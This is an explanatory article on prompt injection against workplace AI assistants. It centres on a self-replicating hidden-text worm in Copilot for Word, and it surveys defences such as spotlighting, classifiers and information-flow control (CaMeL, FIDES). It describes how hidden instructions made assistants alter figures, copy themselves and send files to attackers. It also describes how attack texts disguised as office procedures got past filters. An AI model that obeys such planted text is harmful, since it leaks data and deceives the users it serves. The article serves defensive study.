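A worm can spread more easily by email than through Word documents. An assistant that answers messages sends the copies itself, often to other companies, whereas an employee has to share a Word file. Måløy's file has the advantage of lasting longer, since companies keep financial reports for years and consult them again. It also worked in office software that many companies use. Microsoft says it has more than 30 million paid Copilot seats, according to The Next Web. Willison (2026) wrote that he had seen plenty of white text on white backgrounds, including in job applications, but never an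 example designed to copy itself.

### 144 days and two fixes

Måløy reported the problem to Microsoft in March and gave the company 90 days before he would publish. He extended the deadline twice.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| March 6 | Måløy sends Microsoft his prompts, videos and the steps to reproduce the attack |
| March 31 | Microsoft confirms the behaviour and starts work on a fix |
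| April 3 | Microsoft releases a new "Edit with Copilot" feature as the first fix |
| April 9 | Måløy finds that his original wording fails, then succeeds with a new prompt that changes financial figures |
| June 8 | Microsoft asks him to wait until July 15 |
| July 14 | Microsoft moves Copilot in Word to the model GPT-5.5 as the second fix |
| July 15 | Måløy repeats the whole attack on GPT-5.6, the newest model at the time |
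| July 28 | The attack still works after a further two-week delay, and Måløy publishes |

The April fix blocked the original wording but failed against a different one six days after its release. The July upgrade failed after one day. Måløy had adapted his prompt by then, so newer models may still be harder to fool than older ones, but moving to a stronger model was not enough to stop a patient attacker.

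Microsoft's public statement sounds more confident. "We have addressed the findings reported by the researcher," the company told The Register, according to TechRadar's *Expert warns this dangerous Microsoft Word worm can burrow into Copilot*. Microsoft added that it blocks malicious instructions at several points and keeps strengthening these safeguards. The two accounts are consistent if "findings" means the specific prompts Måløy submitted. Smith, citing the July 30 update to Måløy's post, says Microsoft's measures blocked the original prompts but modified ones still got through.

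Microsoft gave no date for a complete fix. The Hacker News searched the public vulnerability databases when it reported the case and found no CVE identifier for the flaw.

Måløy thinks detection may not be able to fix the problem completely. A model has to read a document to decide whether it is malicious, and by then the text is already influencing the decision. A separate model that checks documents first has the same weakness. iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm* adds that such a checker would have to be about as capable as the model it protects.

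Detection can still be useful even though this argument shows it will never be certain. An attacker who must fool two models will fail more often than one who must fool only one, and this may be enough to bring R below one and stop the spread. Removing invisible text before any model reads the file, as employers can do with résumés, would also help, because the instructions would then have to go unnoticed by human readers in every report they were copied into.

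Måløy also had to decide whether to publish an attack that still worked. He argued that companies can't guard against a risk they haven't heard of, and that silence would not have protected them. His experience supports the second point, since he got around each fix within a week and an attacker could have done the same. He described how the attack works but left out the prompts.

### An internal author and an outside source

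A supplier's brochure still looks like a supplier's brochure after a clerk saves it to a team folder. The infected quarterly report is an internal report that an employee made with the company's own software, and it looks like one. It lists her as the author and is stored in the finance folder. Much of its content is probably also true. It has no Mark of the Web to show that part of it came from the internet, because Word created the file inside the company.

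This makes checking who wrote a document a less reliable alternative to trusting it by its location. A colleague who doubts the report can ask its author, and she will honestly say that she made it with Copilot from the usual sources. She never saw the instructions, and she may not remember the market analysis. If Work IQ chose that file, she may never have known that Copilot used it.

Employees are also more likely to reuse the infected report than the file it came from. IlSoftware.it's *Un worm AI può propagarsi attraverso i documenti Word* points out that companies reuse trusted documents to save time, and that a recent internal report seems more reliable than an incoming attachment. Copilot's search probably also favours the infected report, because last quarter's report resembles this quarter's more closely than an outsider's market analysis does.

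In a related case, Microsoft could use the origin of the text because the mail system had recorded it. Måløy had shown in an earlier disclosure that hidden instructions in outside emails could make Copilot in Outlook change meeting times in a daily summary, put internal material into replies to the attacker, and report a nonexistent cyberattack. Microsoft's protection relies on a tag for outside senders, which administrators have to turn on. According to *CVE-2026-55145 Outlook Copilot Tampering Vulnerability*, the tag lets Microsoft's safeguards isolate untrusted text before Copilot receives it. But if a colleague emails the infected report, the message gets no tag because the sender is internal.

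Måløy's recommended precautions have a similar gap. He advises companies to treat outside documents as untrusted, review attachments before starting a draft, and check Copilot's output before sharing it. Distrusting outside documents protects against the market analysis but not the infected report, which comes from inside the company. A reviewer who checks the output can catch false figures by comparing them with the accounts, but will not see white text without changing the font colour.

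Companies passed on simpler versions of this advice. ACORD's *Copilot Can See Invisible Ink*, a short help-desk notice, tells users to know where their documents came from and to give Copilot's output "a quick read" before sharing it. An employee who knows that the infected report came from the colleague at the next desk could follow both rules and still pass it on.

Smith recommends storing approved sources separately from incoming files, so that Copilot draws only on the approved ones for important reports. That would have kept the market analysis out of the first draft. But once an infected report existed, someone would probably have filed it with the approved sources, because the company had produced it.

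Måløy suggests that generated documents record their source material and the changes the model made. According to TechRadar, this would not prevent an attack but would let a company trace one afterwards. An administrator who found the hidden text in a third-quarter report could follow the records back to the market analysis and find every other file that came from it. Smith advises companies without such records to stop sharing every document made from the suspicious file, compare the figures with trusted records, and restore an earlier version of each document. To do this, someone must first remember which documents came from the file. Deciding how far an assistant should trust a report is harder than tracing its sources, and requires labels that follow text into new documents.

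### Outside text that an employee adopts

Other AI features can also treat a stranger's words as if they came from inside the company. In May 2026 the security company PromptArmor published a test of Copilot Cowork, a Microsoft agent that carries out longer tasks. According to *Can Microsoft Copilot Leak Your Files via Chat?*, hidden instructions in an ordinary shared document made Copilot send the victim's SharePoint or OneDrive files to an address the attacker controlled. The victim only had to ask Copilot to summarise the document. Microsoft had not fixed the problem when the article appeared.

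A file written as instructions for an agent could be more dangerous than a planted document. Suppose an employee downloads a procedure for formatting reports and uploads it as guidance for her agent. She wants the agent to obey the file, so a filter that looks for commands hidden in ordinary text would have no basis for flagging it. A harmful step in the middle of a long procedure would carry her authority, even if she had read only the first page.

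Saved memory works in a similar way. Copilot can remember facts and preferences between conversations, and in June 2026 Måløy showed that a malicious web page could use a "Summarise with Copilot" feature to store an unwanted memory. iTnews reports that the memory persisted across the victim's web and work sessions until someone deleted it by hand. Microsoft fixed this for all customers, who didn't need to do anything. Also in June, Microsoft wrote in a post about AI memory that "prompting alone is not a reliable security boundary" and that ordinary software with fixed rules should control access to memory.

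## Filters and origin labels as replacements for trust by location

A company that no longer trusts text simply for being in SharePoint needs another way to decide what an AI assistant may do with it. Most products use filters, which check the text for signs of an attack. The alternative is to label text by its origin and limit what an agent may do after reading text from outside the company. Labels have stopped attacks in tests where filters failed, but few products use them, and someone has to decide which label each file gets.

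### Marking retrieved text as data

Microsoft's spotlighting technique shows the model which part of its input came from a document. Software changes the retrieved text in one of three ways, shown here for the words "Payment is due".

| Mode | What the software does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Delimiting | Puts a marker before and after the text | `<<Payment is due>>` |
| Datamarking | Puts a special character between the words | `Payment^is^due` |
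| Encoding | Converts the text into a standard code | `UGF5bWVudCBpcyBkdWU=` |

The system prompt explains the change and tells the model not to follow instructions in the changed text. In practice, the marker in the first mode is random, so an attacker can't type it to make the document seem to end early. The fake system message in ShareLeak used a similar trick. Encoding separates the sources most clearly, but the model must decode the text before working on it. Microsoft notes that the modes differ in ease of use, strength, and how much they interfere with the task.

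Software could mark every retrieved passage this way, whether it came from the finance director or a stranger, so nobody would need to know who wrote it. However, Microsoft describes Spotlighting as a way to set apart "potentially untrusted external text", so a developer who counts SharePoint files as internal might leave them unmarked. The model can also ignore the system prompt. Microsoft therefore calls Spotlighting a probabilistic defence, meaning it makes an attack less likely to work. A deterministic defence guarantees that a particular attack fails, whatever the model does.

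### Screening for hostile text

Prompt Shields is also probabilistic. Microsoft trained this classifier on known injection techniques in several languages and keeps updating it. When it flags text, the application must block the text or respond in some other way, because flagging alone does little to stop an attack. When Capsule tested its ShareLeak attack on Copilot Studio, a safety check flagged the attack, but the data still leaked.

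Gemini's check normally leaves out only the suspicious emails and files. If everything the user referred to looks suspicious, Gemini reports that it blocked a security risk. Google asks users to send feedback when they think Gemini made a mistake, but its guidance for administrators does not include an error rate.

Ahmed and colleagues published error rates for a system that combines several defences. It screens the user's question, ranks text by source to keep retrieved passages from overriding the operator's instructions, and checks the answer before the user sees it. In a test on 5,080 samples, these defences cut the success rate of attacks from 71.4% to 11.3% and flagged 4.8% of harmless inputs.

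### When the attacker adapts

Most published success rates come from testing a defence on a fixed list of known attacks, but a real attacker who fails can try something else. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 defences against attackers who adapt. Their software wrote an attack, ran it against the defended system, and used a score of the result to write a better one. They also ran a contest in which more than 500 people looked for attacks by hand.

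| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text as data | Above 95% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor | Separate classifiers | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Separate classifier | 71% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to resist | 96% |

On a fixed list of attacks, the success rate against Spotlighting had been as low as 1%, and MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a rate of 2% against their defense. The contestants found 265 attacks that succeeded against Spotlighting.

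Many successful attack texts looked like office procedures. One described deleting a file as the way company policy required the agent to log a calendar change. Cato's researchers used a similar disguise in ReLeak to get past Microsoft's classifiers. Nasr and colleagues note that classifiers already raised more false alarms than the other defences, and would raise many more if they had to flag such texts.

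These rates overstate what a typical outsider could do, because the attacking software saw the classifier's score after each attempt, whereas a stranger who emails a company usually sees nothing. A patient stranger could still buy the same product and practise on it. We can infer little from these results about how often an ordinary hostile email gets through, but they show that a 1% rate on old attacks doesn't protect against a determined attacker. Nasr and colleagues still consider classifiers useful against unsophisticated attacks.

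According to SecurityBrief, Google's researchers also found that standard defences for Gemini worked against basic attacks but much less well against adaptive ones. Google DeepMind (2025) then trained Gemini on automatically generated attacks, which made attacks succeed less often without much effect on ordinary tasks.

Some researchers try to catch attacks by reading the numbers inside a model while it processes text. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) compared five such methods on two open models, using 2,000 attacks per model and 1,000 harmless texts. The chance that a method scored a random attack higher than a random harmless text ranged from 68% to 94%, where guessing would give 50%. Some methods were better at detecting attacks the model had resisted than attacks it had followed, so a method with a good overall score can still miss the attacks that succeed.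 These methods require access to the model's internals, so companies that use a model through someone else's service cannot run them themselves.

### The figures in 2026 system cards

A system card is the safety report that an AI company publishes with a new model. Several cards from 2026 give success rates for prompt injection.

| Model | Test | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Instructions hidden in material that an agent reads | 3.77% |
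| GPT-5.6 Luna | The same | 2.94% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment, 200 attempts | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer screen, one attempt, no safeguards | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 2.09% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 0.41% |

The GPT-5.6 figures come from TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, the Opus 4.6 figures from VentureBeat, and the last two from Digital Applied (2026), a company blog that quotes Anthropic's card. OpenAI also had GPT-Red, its automated attacker, attack Sol directly, and about 0.05% of those attacks succeeded. Instructions hidden in emails and files, which are the concern for a company's internal repositories, succeeded much more often.

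Each company designs its own tests, so the percentages can't be used to rank companies. VentureBeat makes the same point about two other figures. OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a robustness score of 0.963 for known attacks on one kind of system, and Anthropic reported that an adaptive attacker hijacked a browser agent in 31.5% of attempts before safeguards engaged. Google's card for Gemini 3 discusses prompt injection but gives no rate. Anthropic also cites an outside benchmark, run by the security company Gray Swan, on which Mythos 5 had the best result so far.

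Newer models are probably harder to fool than the ones in the table. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) both appeared in September. But the two results for Opus 4.6 suggest that the setting matters at least as much as the model. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a restricted coding environment, but about one in six attacks succeeded when it could operate a computer screen.

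### A filter that stops 99%

Suppose 5,000 hostile texts reach a company in a year by email, web forms and shared files, and its filter stops 99% of them. Fifty get through. If each text has a separate 1% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of *n* texts passes is

1 − 0.99ⁿ.

That is 10% for ten texts, 63% for a hundred and 99% for five hundred.

Real attempts are not independent. A hundred copies of one email will mostly pass or fail together, and some systems resist however often the attacker tries. In the computer-screen test of Opus 4.6, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded. If attempts had been independent, the attacker would have had an 86% chance of at least one success within ten tries. The actual rate reached only 78.6% by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with safeguards on. Both are still far higher than the rate for a single attempt.

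An attack that passes the filter succeeds only if a search retrieves the text and the model follows it. If the model followed 3.77% of the 50 texts, about two attacks a year would succeed. That estimate is probably too low for careful attackers, because text that reads like ordinary business writing may be more likely to pass the filter and to influence the model.

A filter with the 4.8% false-alarm rate that Ahmed and colleagues measured would wrongly flag 48,000 of a million genuine emails received in a year. If it also caught 4,950 hostile texts that year, more than nine in ten of its alarms would be false. An assistant that silently skipped the flagged emails would give many customers incomplete answers.

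### How origin labels spread

A filter tries to tell from the wording whether a text is hostile. Information-flow control uses the text's origin instead. Software gives each piece of data an integrity label, such as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label that lists who may read it. It then applies one rule to everything that it or a model makes from the data, which is that an output is no more trusted than its least trusted input:

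trust(output) = min(trust(input₁), …, trust(inputₙ)).

Under Biba's low-water mark policy, a person who read less trusted data dropped to that data's level. Similarly, if an assistant summarises a finance memo and a customer's email together, the summary is untrusted because the email is. Only people allowed to read both sources may read the summary. If Ann, Bo and Cai may read the memo, and Bo, Cai and Dee may read the email, only Bo and Cai may read the summary.

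CaMeL applies this idea to agents. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It works roughly as follows:

1. A model turns the user's request into a small program in a restricted form of Python.
2. Separate software runs the program and records where each value came from.
3. Before every action, such as sending an email, the software checks the origins of the values against the company's policy and refuses the action if they break it.

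In CaMeL, the model writes its plan before the agent opens any documents, so a sentence in a document can change a value but cannot add a step. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains that the system treats the language model as a black box and does not depend on it recognising attacks. The paper also warns that Python's flexible features make strong guarantees difficult, and recommends a simpler language designed for security.

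Many office tasks cannot be planned in advance, because the next step depends on what a document contains. FIDES, a system from Microsoft, lets the model plan as it goes. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe these steps:

1. The user's request starts as trusted, and the planning model reads it.
2. When a search returns untrusted text, FIDES stores the text under a name and shows the planning model only the name.
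3. The planning model can pass the named item to another program without reading it, for example to forward an email.
4. If the task requires a summary, a second model with no tools reads the text. FIDES stores its answer under another name, still untrusted.
5. If the next step depends on the content, the second model may answer only yes or no, or choose from a fixed list. The planning model may read that answer, because one word is too little to carry an instruction.
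6. Before each action, ordinary software checks the labels against the policy.

The policy has two main rules. An agent may take a consequential action only based on trusted text, and it may send information only to people allowed to read it. A company can relax the first rule for parts of an action, for instance by requiring that a message's recipient come from trusted text but allowing untrusted text in the body.

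### What the labels cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in four simulated settings and 36 attacker goals. An ordinary agent running on GPT-4o allowed 152 attacks to succeed, compared with 21 for FIDES with its policy checks switched off. With the checks on, no attack got an agent to break the policy, even an ordinary agent that tracked labels but did not hide text.

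The table shows the percentage of tasks that each agent completed when nobody was attacking it.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

With the checks alone, the ordinary agent lost most of its usefulness in banking and Slack. Hiding untrusted text recovered part of the loss. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids. In travel, the policy allowed most actions after the agent had read untrusted text, so the checks did not reduce the ordinary agent's usefulness. FIDES did worse there because GPT-4o often mishandled the named items. OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, raised FIDES's travel score from 41% to 68%, and current models would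 probably do better.

The finding that no attacks succeeded depends on how the researchers set the labels. They marked every field that an AgentDojo attack uses as untrusted, but no company has a list of the places where attackers will write. Costa and colleagues also did not count attacks that only changed the text of an answer. An email could still make the second model return an empty or false summary, so labels do not stop planted falsehoods from reaching a reader.

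Few companies could use either system off the shelf in 2026. SC Media's *Operating inside the lethal trifecta* found no production-grade version of CaMeL and no mainstream agent software that had adopted it. The closest product feature is Google Cloud's check that an agent's proposed action fits the user's request. This check does not depend on labelling every file.

### Paying an invoice

Suppose an accounts clerk asks an agent to prepare payment for the latest invoice from Harlow, a supplier. The agent needs the company's payment policy, which only two finance managers can edit, and the supplier register, which holds Harlow's bank details. Both are trusted, while the invoice is untrusted because Harlow wrote it.

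The planning model reads the policy and the register. FIDES hides the invoice from it, and the second model extracts the amount, €8,400, which remains untrusted. The company lets the agent complete a payment alone only if the payee, the account and the amount all come from trusted text, and it has chosen to send blocked actions to a person.

| Action | Where the deciding information comes from | Result |
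|---|---|---|
| Save a draft payment for the clerk | Register and invoice | Allowed, because no money moves |
| Pay €8,400 to the account in the register | Amount from the invoice | Needs approval |
| Pay €8,400 to the account printed on the invoice | Amount and account from the invoice | Needs approval and a call to Harlow |
| Replace Harlow's account in the register | Account from the invoice | Needs approval and a call to Harlow |
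| Send the payment policy to Harlow | Policy that Harlow may not read | Blocked |

If the company also had a purchase order for €8,400 written by its own staff, the agent could take the amount from that order. The payment would need no approval, because the invoice would only have started the process. Without FIDES's hiding step, the agent would have read the invoice directly, and everything it did afterwards would have been untrusted, including a payment based entirely on the purchase order.

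The labels would not catch a mistake in the trusted documents. If a finance manager had copied Harlow's terms into the payment policy, the agent would treat them as the company's rule.

### Who labels a SharePoint file?

CaMeL and FIDES can only use labels that already exist. Costa and colleagues assume that data arrives with a label or that software can work one out. Their example of a trusted source is a search of a corporate database, which they say returns "confidential and trusted" information. If the database contains enquiries like Joan Petty's, trusting every search result is trust by location again. A vendor's brochure in a team folder would get the same label as the payment policy, and an agent could act on either without approval.

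Costa and colleagues suggest that software could trust a sender's address once the mail server has authenticated it. This protects against a stranger who forges a colleague's address, but not against an attacker who has hijacked the colleague's account or a colleague who unknowingly forwards an infected report.

Several other ways of choosing the label would avoid treating everything internal as trusted, but each has a gap.

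| Who or what sets the label | Where it goes wrong |
|---|---|
| The list of people who edited the file | SharePoint lists the clerk who uploaded the brochure, not the vendor who wrote it |
| A classifier that raises a file to trusted when it finds no attack | The files that fool the classifier become trusted |
| The employee who uploads the file | Employees may click through the question, as they do with Office's Unblock box |
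| The labels of the sources, for a file that an agent writes | Works only if every program keeps the label with the file |

Costa and colleagues say the classifier could be used but warn that it can weaken the guarantee. An attacker who got a file past the classifier once could use that trusted file to influence every later answer.

Labeling documents according to their sources would help most with Måløy's worm. The market analysis came from outside, so Copilot's quarterly report would have been labeled untrusted even though an employee's name was on it, and so would the next quarter's. Word, SharePoint and Copilot's search would all have to preserve the label. Such labels are easily lost. For example, uploading a file to SharePoint already drops its Mark of the Web.

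FIDES can also label fields separately, which would suit a customer database. In Joan Petty's record, the comments would be untrusted and the account manager's name trusted. Her region would also be untrusted, because software worked it out from the postcode she typed. An agent using her region to send her enquiry to the northern sales team would be acting on untrusted data, but a false postcode could at worst send the enquiry to the wrong team.

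### If most files end up untrusted

The rule that protects against the infected report also spreads the untrusted label. Suppose one file in ten is untrusted and each new document draws on five files picked at random. The chance that a new document is untrusted is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. If each document in the next round draws on five files from that batch, 93% of them will be untrusted. Soon almost nothing in a company's repositories could support an action, and Biba's low-water mark policy led to the same result. According to SC Media, pilot projects often fail because companies restrict an agent so much that it achieves little.

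Companies can limit what an agent does with untrusted text instead of keeping the text away from it. An agent that cannot send anything out or change a record can read and summarise an untrusted file without endangering the company's money or data. The travel tasks in AgentDojo show that the checks hinder the agent little when most actions are harmless. Under Meta's Agents Rule of Two, a simple version of this approach for developers, an agent should do at most two of three things without a person's approval: process untrusted input, access sensitive systems, and change things outside itself.

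The rule is incomplete because it does not stop an applicant from raising a résumé screener's score. Ariel Fogel, a researcher at Pillar Security, warned in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (2026) that researchers have shown attacks on agents that have only two of the properties.

Stricter guidance from the SANS Institute and Amazon's cloud division recommends refusing every action by default and having separate software check each permitted one, according to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (2026). The database should also apply the user's permissions before the model receives any records. Neither measure requires labels on files. Help Net Security's *LLM agent security needs more than guardrails* (2026) recommends fixing overshared folders before connecting an assistant to them. In it, Madhu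 Shashanka of the data security company Concentric AI points out that an agent cannot leak a file it cannot read. Restricting access protects secrets, but it does not help with a brochure that the whole purchasing team has good reason to read.

Restricting which web addresses an assistant can open or display can take fairly little work. Embrace The Red reports that Google and ChatGPT let their assistants do so without asking only if the address is already in their search index. A new address that an attacker created to contain a stolen figure would not be there. This limits large leaks but doesn't stop every small one.

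Human approval allows an agent to act on untrusted text when the action is too important for a rule to decide. Copilot in Outlook works this way for drafts, since the employee must press Send. Approval becomes unreliable if most files are untrusted, because people tire of approving requests, as Supabase warned. Outside text can also influence the person who approves. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which a provider's product information contained planted instructions telling an assistant to favour the provider's product and link it to the user's needs. The assistant ran on GPT-5, and six models, including GPT-5, played the users. The instructions raised the share of simulated users who authorised the product by 77.4, 47.0 and 33.7 percentage points in three test environments. Real people may be easier or harder to persuade than these models.

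Approval works better when the screen shows where the important details came from. For Harlow's invoice, the clerk could see "account: supplier register" and "amount: invoice, no matching order" and check only the amount. An agent with origin labels already has this information. Without labels, the clerk sees a neat payment request that the company's own assistant wrote.

Companies can also keep outside material in separate stores, as Smith advised after Måløy's test. Invoices, CVs and customers' messages would go into stores where everything is untrusted, and a small set of policies, price lists and account records would go into stores that only a few named people can change. The label still depends on location, but it is based on who can write there, not on whether a login protects the folder. An agent that uses only the restricted stores for a decision keeps a trusted result, which slows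 the spread of untrusted labels. Team notes, reports that mix sources and other material in between could be untrusted by default and still be useful for reading and drafting.

The small store needs a rule for adding files, because a clerk who thinks Harlow's delivery terms are useful will want to put them where colleagues look for terms. Before a document is added, someone who knows the subject would have to read it, preferably as plain text so that white type shows, and approve it under their own name. A company could do this for a few hundred documents, but not for half a million.
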